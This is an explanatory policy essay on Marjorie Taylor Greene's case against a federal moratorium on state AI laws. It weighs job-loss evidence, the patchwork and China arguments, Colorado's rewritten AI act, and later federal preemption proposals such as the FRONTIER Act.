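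Earlier figures were worse, but AI does not seem to have been the main cause. EIG's *The big exceptions to the American manufacturing jobs decline* found that manufacturing lost 53,000 jobs in the year to June 2026. But makers of electrical and cooling equipment had been adding workers, largely because data centres need their products, so AI was creating some factory jobs, at least while companies were building the centres.

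The total may hide losses among the workers Greene had in mind. *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?* (Chinn, 2026) points out that data from the payroll company ADP show almost no recovery in manufacturing, and that even the official figures show very little for production workers. *American Factories Are Hiring Again. But The Jobs They're Offering Are Changing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that manufacturers cut 244,000 production jobs between 2015 and 2025 while adding 358,000 in management and business. Much of that decade came before today's AI, so the shift is weak evidence for her forecast.

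It is also hard to tell which job losses AI has caused. Labour unions blamed 50 AI-equipped robots for the loss of 1,000 jobs at a General Motors plant, but ITIF replies that the unions ignore the wider troubles of the plant, which mainly makes electric vehicles. Research on older kinds of automation is fairly encouraging. Drives & Controls (2026) describes a study by Aniket Baksy, Daniel Chandler and Peter Lambert, which found that employment tended to rise at British manufacturers that adopted robots or computer-controlled machine tools, and at their competitors. AI that can do a wider range of tasks may have a different effect, and national averages might not reflect a bad year for jobs in northwest Georgia.

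The people AI has hurt so far may not be the ones Greene was worried about. SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, finds no "AI jobs apocalypse" but some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers. The research is unsettled, and a Brookings review includes a 2025 study that found unemployment rose less in the occupations most exposed to AI. But if SIEPR is right, a Georgia law passed in 2025 to protect factory workers from AI would have missed the young white-collar workers who needed it more.

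## How does her case answer the argument for one national standard?

Supporters of a single national standard would say that a badly aimed Georgia law is only part of the problem, because a company selling across the country would have to follow what they call a patchwork of state AI laws.

An AI company usually sells the same software in every state, so each state's law can apply to it wherever it is based. Following many different laws costs money, which small companies can least afford. If a company builds one product to meet the strictest state's law, that state has in effect set the rule for everyone. China benefits if all this slows American companies down.

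OpenAI made a similar case in March 2025, when it asked the White House for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. Adam Thierer also made this case in testimony to Greene's committee, and Mike Johnson used the China argument to defend the moratorium against her.

### What does the patchwork cost?

In his written testimony, Thierer (2025) counts more than 1,000 AI bills introduced in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. But most bills never become law. PolitiFact counted at least 75 measures adopted or enacted in roughly the same months, or about one for every thirteen bills. The comparison is rough, because Thierer's total includes some federal bills and others were still pending. Even so, a company had to obey far fewer than 1,000 laws. The number of laws is also a poor measure of the burden, since one demanding law can cost more to comply with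 than dozens of narrow ones.

Thierer also cites an estimate by the Computer and Communications Industry Association that preemption would improve the federal budget by up to $269 billion over ten years. The association is a trade group for technology companies, which would benefit from preemption. It expects contractors to charge federal agencies less and tax receipts to rise as AI makes workers more productive. The estimate depends on state laws slowing the spread of AI a good deal, which is the point in dispute, and it doesn't measure what companies would spend on complying with those laws.

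The small-company argument is better, but Greene hardly let anyone make it. When Bhavin Shah raised it at the June hearing, Greene interrupted him at "because otherwise" to demand a yes or no answer on federalism, according to the transcript from the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform.

He might have said that separate state laws burden small companies more than large ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that following one state's AI law costs $50,000 and that ten states have such laws. The total of $500,000 would be 10% of revenue for a company that takes in $5 million a year and 0.001% for one that takes in $50 billion. The difference would be smaller if the ten laws were alike or if states exempted small companies. Greene could have suggested exemptions, but each state would have to agree to them.

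Shah gave a figure for one compliance cost, and it was a federal one. He told the committee that he had spent $8.5 million on FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud software for federal agencies, including $600,000 on consultants who helped him work out the process. So a national standard can be very expensive for a small company too. But Shah also complained that every agency seemed to have its own way of buying technology, which is much the same problem as the patchwork of state laws, except that it occurs within one government.

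### Can states compete their way out of it?

Greene's main reply was that states would keep their rules light to attract AI jobs. In her floor speech, printed in the Congressional Record, she said this was how it had been done for "every single innovation". That is wrong. Congress stopped states from regulating airline fares in 1978, for instance, and federal rules govern the labels on medicines.

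The bigger problem is that states compete for companies' offices and data centres, while the laws in dispute mostly depend on where a company has customers. Georgia could win a data centre from California with lower taxes and quicker permits, but the company would still have to follow California's rules on products it sold to Californians. Few companies would give up a market that large to avoid those rules.

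Greene knew that some states would regulate more than others, but she thought that was their own business. She told Caldwell that other states would "make laws and regulate, but that's the states' rights". This concedes part of Johnson's argument, since he warned that "deep blue states" would smother AI with regulation.

She is right about laws on how people use AI. If Colorado requires employers to tell job applicants when AI has screened them, an employer can comply by telling only its Colorado applicants, and Georgians are unaffected.

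Laws on how companies develop AI affect people in other states, because a developer trains a large model once and sells access to it everywhere. Safety tests that California requires therefore affect the model that Georgians use. Greene has no answer to this. A defender could reply that Georgians may benefit from California's tests, but that reply works only when California's rules are good.

### China

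Johnson told Caldwell that fifty states "hyperregulating AI" would have national security implications and could compromise the United States' position against China. He said some of the analysis behind this was classified, so the public can't check that part. He did not name a state law that had held back an American company.

Greene agreed that American companies should compete with China but called destroying federalism for their sake "a fool's errand". Her point was that federalism matters more. Her speech then moved on to food processing, medicines and the danger of war. She never explained why state laws would not slow AI companies down, so she did not answer Johnson's prediction.

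The hearing gave her some support on the prediction. Tim Burchett asked the witnesses how the United States could stay ahead of China in AI, and none of them mentioned state law. Thierer said that America was ahead in building advanced models but that China might be winning at getting its products adopted, so the United States needed more partnerships abroad. Yll Bajraktari wanted the country to out-innovate China, spread American platforms through its allies and slow China down. A state law on AI hiring tools has little to do with most of this. Thierer did tell another member that a national framework was crucial, but he was answering a broader question about what the White House should do.

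One witness rejected the idea of an arms race as "an overblown metaphor", because researchers publish their ideas and companies in every country build on them. The transcript attributes this answer to Thierer, but it was probably Bruce Schneier's, since Thierer had already answered.

Later events also count slightly against Johnson's prediction. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview nine months after the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, so American companies made large advances even though state laws survived. But many of those laws were new or not yet in force, and nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved under the moratorium.

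### Colorado changes its mind

Colorado's 2024 act against AI discrimination was one of the main laws the moratorium's supporters wanted to stop. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

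Greene's side can say that Colorado went too far and then corrected itself without a federal ban. The state postponed its original act before replacing it, so companies never had to comply with the original. But they did have two years of uncertainty about what Colorado would require, which a national standard is supposed to prevent.

Colorado was under legal pressure when it rewrote its 2024 act. Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department had both sued over the law, and the legislature changed it before any court had ruled. It is hard to tell how much of the change came from second thoughts and how much from the lawsuits. Supporters of the original law will see a state giving in to pressure, which is closer to what Greene feared than to the self-correction her argument depends on.

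### The later federal proposals

Greene objected to the moratorium because it would last ten years, came with a promise of federal rules instead of actual rules, and would stop states from doing more. These objections are useful for judging later proposals, but she made them in June 2025, before any of those proposals existed, so she would not necessarily support one that meets them.

| Proposal | Time limit | Federal rules for AI companies | Stricter state laws |
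|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Ten years | None | Mostly blocked |
| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None | None | Open to federal lawsuits and loss of some funds |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years | Yes, for the most advanced models | Blocked over a wide area |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | None in the sponsors' summary | Yes, for the most advanced models | Blocked in three areas |
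| Trahan's update, November 2026 | Full bill text still to come | Yes, for the most advanced models | Allowed |

Trump's executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force that would do nothing but fight state AI laws in court. A state whose AI laws the administration judged "onerous" would also lose access to any BEAD broadband money not meant for building networks. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, wrote that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. He is right that the order repeals nothing by itself, because the task force has to win in court. But the order has no end date, Congress never voted on it, and a state may change its law to avoid a lawsuit.

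In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. This proposal would also pressure states without a decision by Congress.

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC said the framework offered little protection. The framework is a list of recommendations, so Greene's complaint about Johnson's promised bill applies to it too.

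By June the administration had a more definite offer. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration was negotiating to block state AI laws in exchange for passing three measures: the Kids Online Safety Act, the NO FAKES Act against AI imitations of people, and federal age verification. This is close to what Marsha Blackburn had wanted from Congress in 2025, but it does much less for Greene, who talked most about jobs. A law against fake voices would not help a factory worker in northwest Georgia, and the state might have lost the power to help.

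### A three-year ban with rules attached

The first proposal to meet more than one of Greene's objections was the Great American AI Act, a draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered it on 4 June. The draft included real federal rules. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists requirements for developers of the most advanced models to be open about safety and report serious incidents, as well as protection for whistleblowers and a role for independent checkers.

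Three years is also a much shorter wait than ten if a new harm appears. But Congress could keep extending the ban, as it did with the internet tax moratorium.

The draft was weakest on leaving room for the states. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. She said it would trade away state laws on child safety, civil rights and consumer protection.

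Bullock's criticism in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) carries more weight because he calls the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for advanced AI. He still thinks its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. The draft's federal rules covered advanced models, but its preemption went much further, so states would have lost power over subjects that Congress had not dealt with. Greene made the same complaint about the moratorium.

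### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. It would preempt much less state law, though Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that its sponsors still wanted to avoid a patchwork.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Every developer of such a model would have to publish a report on the model's abilities and risks and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a published safety plan and a yearly independent audit. Developers with more than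 $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety continuously.

Under the bill, the commerce secretary could restrict or suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

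In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on developers for transparency, outside audits or incident reporting related to catastrophic risk from advanced models. According to the summary, the clause is aimed at safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, their laws protecting minors, their rules for their own use of AI and their power over the businesses and people who use it. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive reports and enforce the federal rules.

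This approach is the best answer to the problem that Greene could not solve. It stops states from setting rules on how developers manage the risks of a model sold everywhere, which are some of the hardest rules to keep inside one state, but still lets states regulate how AI is used. Georgia could still limit how factories use AI to replace workers, a limit the moratorium would probably have blocked.

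The FRONTIER Act would do little for Shah, though. He told the hearing that his company builds applications on top of other companies' models. The bill would block state laws aimed at much bigger companies, but state laws on using AI at work would still apply to his customers, and perhaps to him. Small companies were the most sympathetic part of the case for a national standard, and the bill would not solve most of their problem.

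It also does not fully address Greene's worry about an unpredictable technology. The summary mentions no end date for the preemption. It mentions a power for the Commerce Department to raise the size thresholds by regulation, but none to lower them. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, Congress might have to amend the law before the federal rules covered it. A state might be able to step in, depending on how courts read the preemption clause.

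### Trahan's floor

On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated bill that would leave more power to the states. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill calls for floor preemption, which would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

A federal minimum would meet Greene's objection that states could not do more, but it conflicts with her argument about competition. She expected many states to attract AI companies with light rules, and Georgia could not offer developers lighter safety rules than the federal ones. The minimum would restrict only states that wanted more lenient rules, which is an odd result for a conservative case for states' rights.

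A federal minimum would also fall far short of one national standard. Companies would have to meet the minimum and then whatever California added, so California could still set terms for models used in Georgia. Someone would have to decide which law is more protective. If a state demanded faster incident reports but weaker audits than the federal law, it isn't obvious whether its law should stand as a whole, in part or not at all.

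None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to committee on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). As of mid-September, House leaders had not brought even committee-approved AI bills to the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached the House Floor*, 2026). Trahan said in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the full text of the updated bill would follow. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, when any bill that has not passed expires and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.
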